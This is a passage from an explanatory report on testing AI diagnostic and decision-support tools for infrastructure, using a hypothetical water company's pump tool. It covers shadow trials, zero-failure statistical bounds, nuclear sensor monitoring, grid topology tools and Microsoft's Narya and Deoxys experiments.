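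Even the harder injected faults are tidier than natural ones. An injected fault starts at a known moment, usually in an otherwise healthy system. Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults and dropped 69 cases because the period before the fault wasn't clean. A bearing in service may wear for months while its sensor deteriorates and fitters work on the pipe next to it. In a workshop, engineers can cut a notch in a bearing and get a clear, regular vibration, which is much easier to recognise than the early signs of poor lubrication.

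Injected faults are still useful for checking that a tool recognises rare faults the company has no records of. But the company needs faults that occurred naturally to estimate how often the tool will be right in service.

### Why a fluent explanation proves little

A language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as convincingly as a right one. Lu and colleagues examined 154 wrong diagnoses by the agent ThinkDepth.ai. In 54.0% of the failures with Sonnet and 68.3% of those with Qwen, the agent claimed, without testing the link, that one service had affected another. It interpreted silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30.0% of the Sonnet failures and 44.2% of the Qwen failures.

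A lack of reported errors can mislead a diagnosis. In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, an inventory service stopped receiving requests because of a configuration fault. It reported no errors, while the shopping cart service that depended on it reported hundreds. Flow-of-Action and mABC both identified the cart as the cause. It was true, and easy to show, that the cart was failing and customers were seeing errors, but the fault was elsewhere. Similarly, a pump that has lost its drive may stop vibrating while the pump beside it takes on the load and shakes.

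A long investigation doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. In Lu and colleagues' study, the agents that investigated step by step took more rounds on the cases they got wrong, up to 11.4 more on average.

To find out whether an explanation depends on its evidence, testers can first check that each reading the tool cites supports the claim it is cited for. They then delete or change the decisive reading and run the case again. For example, if the tool still diagnoses a bearing fault after testers replace the bearing's vibration data with a healthy pump's, it was probably relying on something else, such as how common bearing faults are.

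Checks like these can also improve the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues added two checks to existing agents, one to ground the agents' claims in data and one to verify their conclusions. The share of correctly identified services rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across the setups they tested.

### Nuclear plant sensors, a case a regulator accepted

Nuclear plants have used a much simpler diagnostic method, online monitoring, for years, and the US regulator, the NRC, has examined the evidence for it in detail. The readings of pressure transmitters, the sensors that measure pressure, level and flow, can drift from the true value. Plants traditionally calibrate each transmitter during refuelling outages, checking it against a reference and adjusting it if necessary. Online monitoring compares the readings of several transmitters that measure the same thing. If one deviates too far from the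 group's average, staff check it at the next outage but can leave the others until later.

The NRC first approved the approach in 2000, with fourteen conditions. According to the Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, the industry found a few of the conditions too restrictive and costly, and did not adopt the approach. In July 2020, a US company, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), submitted a new method in a topical report, a document that many plants can cite in their own applications. The NRC issued its safety evaluation on 11 August 2021. In *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2*, Holonich (2021) confirmed for the NRC that the revised report was acceptable to the extent set out in that evaluation.

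The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* begins its review of the evidence with the ways a transmitter can fail. Earlier studies had identified 35, of which drift monitoring could detect 31. The other four involved changes in the fluid inside the transmitter or blocked holes that slow its response. The reviewers noted that the existing calibrations did not test for these four either, so relying on monitoring would not make them harder to find.

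The strongest evidence came from Sizewell B, a British plant that ran online monitoring and manual calibration at the same time.

| Result at Sizewell B | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Both methods agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged a transmitter that manual calibration found acceptable | 17.7% |
| Manual calibration found a problem that monitoring had missed | 0.5% |

Staff calibrated the transmitters whether or not monitoring had flagged them, so they could count the misses as well as the false alerts. The table doesn't show how many transmitters had drifted, but data from other plants suggest that about 10% need adjustment in a typical fuel cycle. If that was also true at Sizewell B, monitoring caught about 95% of the transmitters that needed adjusting, and about 35% of its flags were right. The water company's tool has similar figures, at 95% and 27%. The nuclear plant can tolerate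 this many false flags because each one leads only to a calibration that staff would have done anyway under the old schedule. At the water company, a false alert leads to a recommendation to switch pumps.

The reviewers worried most that all the transmitters in a group might drift together, because the average would drift with them and none would stand out. AMS compared monitoring results with later manual calibrations for hundreds of transmitters and found no case of this. Even so, the NRC requires plants to describe how they will set a maximum interval, called a backstop, within which they calibrate at least one transmitter in each group regardless of what the monitoring shows.

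The approval also covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters. In normal operation, a transmitter may never be exposed to the pressure at which it would have to trigger a shutdown, so data from normal operation may not show that it works at that pressure. If a plant can't show this another way, it must leave that transmitter on the old schedule. Each plant must also justify changes to its own operating requirements.

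AMS reports that Vogtle was the first plant to use the approved method, at its units 1 and 2. AMS later counted six reactor units with approval and applications for 11 more.

The water company could adopt the backstop at little cost. Once a year, at each station, fitters would open one pump that the tool had rated healthy. If hot weather or a faulty shared power supply had distorted all the readings at a station, the inspection could reveal it. The inspections would also give the company a direct, if small, sample of the faults that the tool misses.

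## Running the system beside live operations, and how many cases are enough

Replay covers faults that someone has already investigated, so it can't show how the tool will perform under next month's weather, sensors and repair work. To test that, the hypothetical water company needs a shadow trial, in which the tool runs on live data while the engineers work as if it weren't there.

### How to run a shadow trial

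The company first freezes the version, which covers the model, its prompts, the alert thresholds, the data feeds and any documents that an agent can search, since a change to any of them can change the recommendations. It then logs each recommendation with the version, the inputs at that moment and the operating conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar log for self-driving cars and shows that recording failures without their type can make an assessment dangerously optimistic. For an agent, Du and colleagues would also keep a searchable log of every tool call, with its arguments and result.

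A short dry run should come before the official trial starts. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a software checker that monitors a live AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On the day its developers connected it, it raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that around ten content sources legitimately repeat, and the alarm would have recurred every day. They fixed the problem within hours and then began the registered trial, which ran for 26 days without an alarm. They also decided which days to exclude before they read any of the data.

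During the trial, the system saves each recommendation directly to a log that the project team can't edit, before anyone knows what happened to the equipment. Operators shouldn't see the recommendations. If they read that pump 14 has a worn bearing, they may inspect it early, and the fitter's report may then repeat the tool's diagnosis. But the company can't withhold a warning of imminent danger. One engineer outside the control room could read every alert, pass on those that meet a written danger threshold, and mark them so that analysts can treat them separately.

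Some trials deliberately show the outputs to staff. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a shadow pilot that measures how useful security analysts find the outputs and how much time they save. These measurements are worth having, but they don't give a clean estimate of how often the advice would do harm.

Once the outcome is known, two experienced engineers use a rule the company wrote beforehand to judge whether each recommended switch would have been harmful. A colleague rewrites the tool's recommendations and the engineers' own decisions in one standard form and mixes them, so that the judges can't tell the source. The colleague also plants some harmful recommendations to measure how many the judges catch. It is often hard to say what a switch that nobody made would have done, and a strict count treats undecided cases as harmful.

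The company's last step before starting the trial is to set the stopping rule, which specifies how many cases to include, how many harmful ones to accept, and which cases to exclude.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fraction *p* of the tool's recommendations would do harm, and that the cases are independent. The chance that one recommendation is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

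(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% means that a tool with a harmful rate above the limit would pass such a trial less than one time in 20. The chance that this particular tool is good enough isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the company knew about the tool beforehand.

| Limit on the harmful rate | Cases needed | Harmful cases allowed | Time at 142 cases a year |
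|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 142 | 0 | 1 year |
| 1% | 299 | 0 | 2.1 years |
| 1% | 473 | 1 | 3.3 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0 | 21 years |
| 0.07%, the company's tolerance | 4,253 | 0 | 30 years |

A year with no harmful recommendations therefore supports an upper limit of 2.1% on their rate, or about three a year, but the company tolerates only one every ten years. By the same formula, the software checker's 26 days without an alarm are compatible with false alarms on nearly 11% of days.

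For 99% confidence, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a factor of 4.6 instead of 3, which raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 459.

A trial that allows no failures will also reject some good tools. If a tool's true harmful rate were 0.1%, a trial requiring 299 clean cases would reject it 26% of the time. A trial of 473 cases that allows one failure would reject it only 8% of the time. The company has to choose between these plans before it starts. If it aims for 299 clean cases, sees one failure and then extends the trial to 473, a tool with a harmful rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) offers estimates that stay valid whenever testing stops, but they are for programs that testers can run on randomly sampled inputs, and a live pumping station doesn't provide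 such inputs.

### What breaks the calculation

Repeated alerts are the most common problem. Suppose 60 of the year's 104 false alerts come from three loose sensors. Those 60 are closer to three independent cases than to 60. Counting them as three leaves 85 independent cases in the year and raises the limit from 2.1% to 3.5%. Engineers should group alerts with a common cause before counting cases.

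A longer trial doesn't always solve this problem. Salako and Muhammad calculated what a very cautious assessor could claim if they doubted that the outcomes were independent. The assessor's confidence in a 1% limit rose at first as clean cases accumulated, then fell towards zero. An unreliable system can also produce a long clean run if conditions stay easy.

A trial from October to March contains no summer peaks in demand, so its limit applies only to winter. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs puts software into maintenance mode, where it stops performing its critical function. If that combination never occurred in the supplier's records but occasionally occurs at a new site, the software will fail there despite its clean history. The water company should run its trial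 for at least a full year and report each season separately, though a season has only about 36 cases, enough for a limit of 8%.

Cases from an old model can't simply be added to those from a new one, so collecting 2,995 cases would mean leaving the tool unchanged for 21 years. No vendor is likely to support it for that long.

After a failure is fixed, keeping it in the count and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count at zero, according to an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). In one example, a target that requires 4,602 cases without a failure requires 9,229 in total after a single failure.

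Some emergencies will probably never occur during the trial. If a main bursts during a drought once every 20 years on average, a two-year trial has about a 90% chance of missing it. The 299 clean cases would then provide no evidence about the tool's advice in that emergency, and the company should exclude such emergencies from its claim or test the tool on them in another way.

The formula also assumes that the judges spot every failure. If they caught only 80% of the planted cases, 299 apparently clean cases would support a limit of 1.25%, not 1%.

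### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Thirty years is a mild case of a problem long known in civil aviation, where aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what someone with no prior knowledge could conclude from *t*₀ hours without failure. They put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. An observer would therefore need to have seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. On the same reasoning, ten years without failure at the water company would give it an even chance of another ten.

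In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system between its 40th and 130th failures. The estimated mean time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes prevent fewer failures.

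People have since cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they never set one, because what testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. A cloud operator with 1,000 independent recommendations a week could gather 2,995 cases in three weeks. The invented company's target is out of reach because pumps fail too rarely to test against it, not because the target is especially strict.

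### Ways to need fewer live cases

An assessor can use prior evidence to help decide how many cases are enough. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a degree of belief about the tool and updates it as cases arrive. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop a cautious variant, in which the assessor specifies only part of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

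Suppose that replay and engineering analysis have made the assessor 90% confident that the harmful rate is within the company's 0.07% tolerance. The assessor has no view about where the rate lies if it isn't. The worst assumption is that the other 10% of belief sits just above 1%, because a tool that barely breaks the limit is the hardest to catch. After *n* clean cases, the confidence that the rate is no more than 1% is

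0.9 × 0.9993ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9993ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

An assessor who starts at 90% confidence reaches 95% after 80 cases, or about seven months, instead of 299. But an assessor who starts at 50% needs 315 cases, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the initial 90%, and somebody has to justify that figure.

A vendor's track record won't easily justify running fewer cases. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Five successful installations would give 6/7, or 86%, and the company would then need 124 clean cases. But an installation counts as successful here only if its rate of harmful recommendations was within 0.07%, and each site would have needed decades to establish that.

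A more cautious prior belief can also increase the number of cases required. In Salako and Muhammad's 2025 example, meeting the same target takes 4,602 clean cases with an ordinary prior belief and 46,861 with one of their worst-case priors. Bayesian methods are still useful here, mainly because the assessor has to state the prior belief, which lets a reviewer challenge it.

Simulation can supply the emergencies that a live trial misses. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. Their figure of 1.1 million years assumed ten inputs a second. For a system that receives one input a day, testing would take about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. The pump tool assesses each pump weekly, so a simulated network could put it through thousands of droughts and burst mains in a short time. Engineers would then weight the results by how common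 each condition is. If 10% of the advice in droughts were harmful and droughts accounted for 1% of recommendations, drought advice alone would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful advice, which is more than the company tolerates.

Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment is accurate and whether answers are judged correctly. A simulator that underestimates pressure surges will pass the same harmful switch 3,000 times. The company should first check that the simulator reproduces recorded surges.

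The most practical answer for the water company is probably to rest the claim on a simpler safeguard. Suppose an independent check confirms the standby's flow before the first pump stops, and that it lets through at most one harmful switch in 20. The tool itself may then give harmful advice up to 1.4% of the time, which takes 212 clean cases to show, or about 18 months. Engineers can test the check separately by closing valves on purpose, and 59 successful blocks in a row would support the one-in-20 figure. That makes 271 cases instead of 4,253. (Two 95% limits multiplied together hold with at least 90% confidence, so a company that wants 95% overall needs somewhat more of each.)

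This works only if the check catches the kinds of harm that the tool causes and doesn't fail in the same cases as the tool. A flow check won't detect that the operator is about to stop the wrong pump. If the tool and the check read the same faulty sensor, both may be wrong at once. Littlewood and Strigini report that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the planted tests should include the situations that are hardest for the tool.

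### Parallel runs at a nuclear plant and in air traffic control

The closest match to what the water company needs is the trial at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where staff also calibrated the sensors that the monitoring hadn't flagged. The software used no machine learning, but the trial's design would suit an AI tool equally well.

Air traffic control also uses shadow mode to prepare new systems. In DIGITS, a project that ended in December 2020, the German, Italian and UK air traffic services used shadow mode to test sharing predicted flight paths. ATC Network's *ATM Awards 2020* reports that the trials showed the technology was on track for implementation, but this finding does not give a failure rate.

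AI agents that direct aircraft are at an earlier stage. Project Bluebird, which includes the UK air traffic service NATS and the Alan Turing Institute, tests them in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the tests adapt the assessment NATS uses for trainee controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports two rounds, in January and August 2025. Each agent had three 30-minute runs, and a separate assessor moderated the results. A rule-based agent went from "Unsatisfactory" in all four competencies to "Satisfactory" in three.

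Three runs are enough to guide development, but even three perfect ones would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% per run. Examiners also judge human trainees on short tests, but they have years of experience with how people who pass go on to perform, and nobody has that experience with these agents.

The project planned its first live shadow trial for 2026. Under the plan described in Aerospace America, an agent receives real-time aircraft locations and trajectories but sends instructions only to simulated aircraft, and the team compares its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the controller left alone, the simulated flight follows a different path from the real one, and the comparison then depends on how well the twin predicts how the real aircraft would have flown if it had received the agent's instruction.

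## Showing that a recommended change will help before it is applied

A shadow trial can show how often the fictional company's tool finds a real fault, but not whether a recommended switch would have helped, because nobody makes the switch during the trial. If engineers leave pump 14A running and it breaks down, they still don't know whether the standby, pump 14B, would have coped. If they switch to 14B, they don't find out how long 14A would have lasted.

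*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in Microsoft's cloud where software predicted a 70% chance that a machine would fail. Nobody acted on the prediction, and 31 hours later the machine crashed and took 17 customers' virtual machines offline. Levy and colleagues conclude that acting would have spared those customers a long disruption. This is plausible, but the case shows only what happened when nobody acted. The suspected fault was in a disk, and in a later trial on failing disks the same team found that few virtual machines could be moved in time.

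Agreement with operators doesn't show that a tool's recommendations will help. Suppose the tool and the engineers choose the same action for 90% of alerts. If the engineers habitually switch pumps too early, the tool could reach 90% by copying that habit. In the other 10%, the tool's choice might be better or worse than the engineers', but nobody tried it.

There are five ways to estimate the missing outcome, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

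| Method | Where the missing outcome comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering calculation | Known equations | The equations and the values entered describe this plant today |
| Simulator or digital twin | A model of the plant run forward in time | The model is accurate for this type of change, as well as for ordinary running |
| Estimation from past decisions | Similar cases in which someone chose the other action | The records include whatever influenced the choice, and both actions had a real chance |
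| Canary trial | The change itself, on a small part of the plant | The small part resembles the rest, and the effect doesn't grow with scale |
| Controlled comparison | Cases assigned at random to different actions | One case doesn't affect another, and there are enough of them |

### Calculating and simulating the result

An engineering calculation is enough to check some parts of a recommendation. Suppose the main needs 80 litres a second, which requires 45 metres of head (the height to which the pump could lift the water). The manufacturer's curve for the standby pump gives 50 metres at that flow, so the pump should be adequate. But if wear has reduced its head by 10%, there is no margin left. An engineer who checks the calculation should therefore ask when somebody last measured the pump's output.

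A simulator also shows what happens over time, such as the dip in pressure while one pump slows and the other speeds up. If the simulator is a digital twin, staff usually keep it matched to the plant by feeding it live readings. Because these readings keep correcting the twin's errors, they can make it look more accurate than it is. To test the twin without them, engineers stop the feed just before a recorded switch between pumps, let the twin predict the next half hour, and compare the prediction with the recorded readings. They should use switches that were not used to tune the model. Even weeks of accurate predictions during steady running are little evidence that the model can predict a switch.

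The test measures the twin's error, which can then be compared with the safety margin. Suppose that in 20 recorded switches the twin's lowest predicted pressure was always within 0.3 bar of the true one, and the main must stay above 2.0 bar. A predicted low of 2.2 bar then isn't good enough, but 2.6 bar probably is. Even with no larger error in 20 switches, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about one in seven, at 95% confidence, for the share of switches that would have one.

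A further difficulty in simulating computer failures is that no equation gives the right answer. To test *Deoxys*, a system that chooses how to recover unresponsive machines at Microsoft, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a simulator from historical failures that engineers had verified. Over 10,000 simulated failures, Deoxys averaged 4.8 units of downtime, compared with 5.6 for the best rival method and 12.1 for choosing at random. Deoxys was later tried in production but the rival was not, so only the simulator supports the claim that Deoxys beats it by 14%.

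### How an optimiser exploits a simulator's errors

Searching for the best action makes a simulator's errors more harmful. Suppose a tool compares 100 possible changes, each with a true benefit of zero, and the simulator's estimate of each benefit is off by a random amount, typically about 5 percentage points. The changes with the largest overestimates will rank highest, and on average the top one will appear to bring an improvement of about 12.5 percentage points. A wider search makes this worse because it includes more extreme errors. If the model is wrong in a consistent way, for instance because it ignores pressure surges, an optimiser will tend to select the changes that cause them.

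A second model can catch these cases if its errors differ from those of the first. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) uses a simplified linear model to search for better ways to connect a test network, then checks the best ones against the full equations for alternating current. The check helps little if both models share the mistake, such as a wrong demand forecast. Engineers can also exclude changes outside the range in which they have validated the simulator, and require a predicted benefit well above the simulator's usual error.

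Someone still has to check a recommended plan against the grid, even if a better search algorithm produced it. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes a method that finds provably optimal switching plans for a day on a power grid. The proof applies only to the paper's model, which is simplified and covers only overheating of lines.

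### GridOptions, a grid tool that relies on calculation

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses calculations to evaluate proposed changes before making them. Its GridOptions tool recommends ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when a power line would have to carry more than its limit. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room.

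Grid operators usually relieve congestion by paying some generators to produce less and others to produce more. They can instead change how lines connect inside a substation. The lines attach to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one bar to another. When operators open the coupler and divide the lines between the bars, one junction becomes two, and power that used to pass straight through has to take another route.

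Power divides among parallel routes in inverse proportion to their impedance. If 100 megawatts can take two routes, and the second has three times the impedance of the first, the first carries 75 megawatts and the second 25. If the first route's limit is 70 megawatts, it is overloaded. Switching that lengthens this route and raises its impedance by half would reduce its load to about 67 megawatts and increase the second's to about 33. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that such switching uses circuit breakers the grid already has, many of which can withstand tens of thousands of operations. But a change in one substation can alter flows across the whole network, and the number of possible combinations of switch settings is enormous.

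*C2* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first version of GridOptions narrows down the possible changes. The tool covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have multiplied. It runs on the evening before each operating day, using the real grid model and the next day's forecasts. The full procedure has five steps.

1. A fast, simplified load-flow calculation works out the power on every line for every allowed arrangement and time of day. It covers the intact grid and each case in which one element has failed. No arrangement may have more than three open couplers, and none may leave part of the grid cut off after a single failure.
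2. A filter keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches, because operators prefer not to switch often.
3. A search strings these together into plans for the whole day. It trades lower line loading against fewer and simpler switching actions.
4. A selection step picks 20 to 30 plans that differ in which substations they use.
5. The commercial simulator that operators already use recalculates these plans with the full alternating-current equations.

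Operators then compare the plans on a screen that lists, for each hour, the highest line loading with and without a failure and the number of substations they would have to switch. One plan keeps every coupler closed all day, which operators prefer when it is feasible. Including this default lets them see what an alternative gains over leaving the grid alone. Operators make the final choice and may reject every plan for reasons the tool has no data on.

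TenneT first deployed a simpler version with a fixed shortlist of plans, because the full calculation took too long and operators would have had to understand a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening. The team could update the shortlist about once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators. Only the final check and the display ran afresh each day.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the calculated loading of congested lines by 10–20% and clearly improve on those that operators often consider. They don't report how often operators applied a plan, what the lines then carried, or how much TenneT saved on paying generators. The last step of the procedure guards against errors in the simplified calculation but not against errors in the forecast, because both calculations use the same forecast. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data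 are usually flawed and propose re-evaluating the plans later with real-time data.

Comparing the plan engineers used with the plans they rejected and the default would be a strong test, and power grids are unusually well suited to it. Opening a coupler doesn't change the wind or the sunshine, and hardly changes how much electricity people use. The next day, engineers can enter the measured generation and demand and recalculate the flows for each plan. They can check the calculation for the plan they used against the meters. If it matches, they have good reason to trust the figures for the others.

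Later work has mostly made the search faster or more realistic. El Manyari (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, describes a learning-based method, tested on TenneT's historical data, that produces a day's plan in four to seven minutes. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) covers larger European grids, but each test uses a single moment of one past day, and the same optimisation gives very different results at other moments. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) had earlier described a system, in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, that cut the generator adjustments needed by 60% on average, also in simulation. None of these figures comes from a live grid where operators followed the advice.

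In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed grid arrangements, asked whether they would implement them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser. The reasons are more useful than a count of agreements because an engineer can check each one. Operators might refuse an arrangement because a switch can't be operated remotely, which is a fact the model was missing. But if they refuse because they have never done it that way, the new constraint may rule out a good plan.

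### Estimating the effect from past decisions

For the pump recommendation, hydraulic calculations can predict the pressure after a switch, but no equation can predict the date a worn bearing will seize. The company could instead compare what happened when engineers responded differently to similar alarms.

Suppose an operator has records of 200 pump vibration alarms from before it had the AI tool. After each alarm, engineers either switched to the standby pump or left the pump running, and the records show whether an emergency call-out followed within a month.

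| Alarm (invented) | Action taken | Cases | Call-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Switched | 80 | 16 |
| Strong | Left running | 20 | 8 |
| Mild | Switched | 20 | 1 |
| Mild | Left running | 80 | 8 |

Switching pumps halved the call-out rate, from 40% to 20% among strong alarms and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. The overall rates were still similar, with call-outs following 17 of the 100 switches and 16 of the 100 decisions to leave the pump running, because engineers mostly switched the pumps that were in worse condition.

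*Off-policy evaluation* corrects for this by estimating how a new decision rule would have performed from records made under an old one. The simplest version gives more weight to actions that the old rule seldom took:

estimated average outcome = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) ÷ μ(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *yᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of past decisions. For each one, *x* is what the engineers knew, *a* is the action they took and *y* is the outcome. The old rule would choose that action in that situation with probability μ, and the new rule would choose it with probability π.

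For a rule of always switching, π is 1 for every switch and 0 otherwise. Engineers switched after 80% of strong alarms, so each of those switches counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times. They switched after 20% of mild alarms, so each of those switches counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times.

- Always switch: (16 × 1.25 + 1 × 5) ÷ 200 = 12.5% call-outs
- Never switch: (8 × 5 + 8 × 1.25) ÷ 200 = 25% call-outs

The first estimate depends heavily on the 20 mild alarms after which engineers switched. If three of those had led to call-outs instead of one, the estimate would rise from 12.5% to 17.5%. If engineers had never switched after a mild alarm, μ would be zero and the records could not support any estimate for that case. This problem arises wherever staff follow a fixed rule, which is why Levy and colleagues object that records made under such a rule don't show what another action would have achieved.

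The method also fails if engineers acted on something they didn't record. For example, they may have switched after a mild alarm only when a fitter disliked the sound of the pump. Those pumps were then in worse condition than they appear in the records, so the estimate understates the benefit of switching, however much data is collected.

Deoxys had data that were easier to learn from. They covered 20,218 events in which an automatic rule, with some randomness, had chosen between restarting a machine and moving its virtual machines elsewhere. The rule used diagnostic signals that the company had recorded, so unrecorded factors could have had little influence on its choices. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict the downtime from the signals and another to predict the action. A third model then related the parts of the downtime and the action that the signals didn't explain to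 each other. In the raw data, moving the virtual machines generally went with less downtime. After the correction, the model estimated that in about a quarter of all events the rule had moved them when a restart would have been better.

The water company could make its future records more useful by having engineers note, for each alarm, which action they rejected and why. When they consider either action acceptable, they could choose between them at random and record the odds.

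### Canary trials and controlled comparisons

Zhao and colleagues propose checking the preconditions, analysing what else the change could affect, and doing a dry run where the system allows one, all before a canary trial. They would also decide in advance which readings are acceptable, and reverse the change if it doesn't produce them.

Canary trials are good at catching gross mistakes but poor at measuring rare harm or modest benefits. Ten good switches in a row are still compatible with harm in about a quarter of all switches. Small trials can also miss problems that appear only at scale. Starting one standby pump has little effect on a station's electricity supply, but starting 20 together might trip it. Without a comparison group, operators also can't tell whether a quiet month was due to the change or the weather.

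A controlled comparison provides such a group by assigning cases at random. When engineers would accept either an immediate switch or an inspection within two days, the water company could choose between them at random. It should leave out any pump that is the only protection for a main. If the true call-out rates were 12.5% and 25%, the company would need about 150 alerts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 142 alerts a year, the comparison would take a little over two years, or longer if many alerts were unsuitable.

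### Narya, a cloud tool that learned from trials in production

The one controlled outcome that Zhao and colleagues found came from Narya, a tool that maintains the machines hosting virtual machines for Microsoft's customers. Its developers, Levy and colleagues, tested preventive actions on live machines rather than relying on offline estimates, because too many factors affect whether an action works.

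Narya predicts failures using 51 expert-written rules and a model trained on readings from the disks, memory, processors and operating system. Levy and colleagues count a prediction as right if the machine fails from the suspected fault, or if engineers confirm the fault after Narya has acted. By this measure, 79.5% of predictions were right, and they covered 50.7% of the failures. Confirming the fault afterwards gives some evidence of what would have happened if Narya hadn't acted, as opening pump 14A after a switch would.

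Narya can steer new work away from a suspect machine or block it, move running virtual machines elsewhere, restart the machine's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, or take the machine out of service for diagnosis. It tests fixed combinations of these actions, and it can also do nothing, which gives the developers a baseline. The previous policy was the same for every suspect machine. It blocked new work, moved the virtual machines it could, waited seven days, then forced off the rest and sent the machine for repair. If the machine was healthy, this disrupted customers needlessly.

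In each experiment, Narya randomly assigned suspect machines to actions and counted interruptions to virtual machines. Several details of this experimental design would suit other infrastructure.

- A machine keeps the same action throughout an experiment, because its successive faults are related.
- Counting starts when Narya decides, even if the action comes later. Otherwise a slow action would escape blame for failures that happened while it was pending.
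- The count includes interruptions on the machines that receive the moved work.
- Observation lasts 10 to 30 days, since some actions only postpone a failure.

The experiments that reached a clear answer took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5. Two others never reached one, probably because the actions they compared were about equally good. Narya's developers later added a method that gradually assigns more machines to the action that is doing best while still trying the others. Because the assignments were random and the software logged their probabilities, the developers could use off-policy evaluation to estimate how the new method would have performed earlier. They estimated that it would have led to 14.4% fewer interruptions than the fixed experiments over two months.

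Several results contradicted what the engineers expected. For one disk error, they expected moving the work away to help, because 85% of affected machines failed within a week. At first the trial showed no significant benefit, because many machines failed too fast. After some months it showed a benefit of about 28%, mostly because blocking new work avoided repeated failures. Restarting the operating system had done well in a few offline tests for the same error, but when Narya tried it on 51 machines in production, it failed on all of them because they didn't meet the preconditions.

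For another kind of fault, taking machines out of service was a mistake. Microsoft switched everywhere to returning them to use after a waiting period, which prevented about half of the interruptions linked to that fault.

Levy and colleagues estimated in 2020 that Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the old policy. The estimate is for March 2020, when nine experiments were contributing, although Narya had been running for 15 months by the time of publication. Monthly estimates for that year mostly lay between 20% and 40%. Choosing the best available action in every case would have achieved a 35% reduction in March. The percentages refer to interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets, and the developers projected them from the experimental groups to all of Microsoft's machines. These estimates are still much better evidence than a simulation, because the failures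 and the customers were real.

Deoxys, which complements Narya by handling machines that have already stopped responding, has since produced a comparable result in a controlled trial. From February to June 2023, Microsoft randomly assigned machines in 23 regions to Deoxys or to the old rule. Zhang and colleagues report 53% less downtime per virtual machine and 49.5% fewer interruptions, based on 802 events under Deoxys and 845 under the old rule. The trial left out the 45% of events in which diagnosis gave a clear answer or the machine recovered in time.

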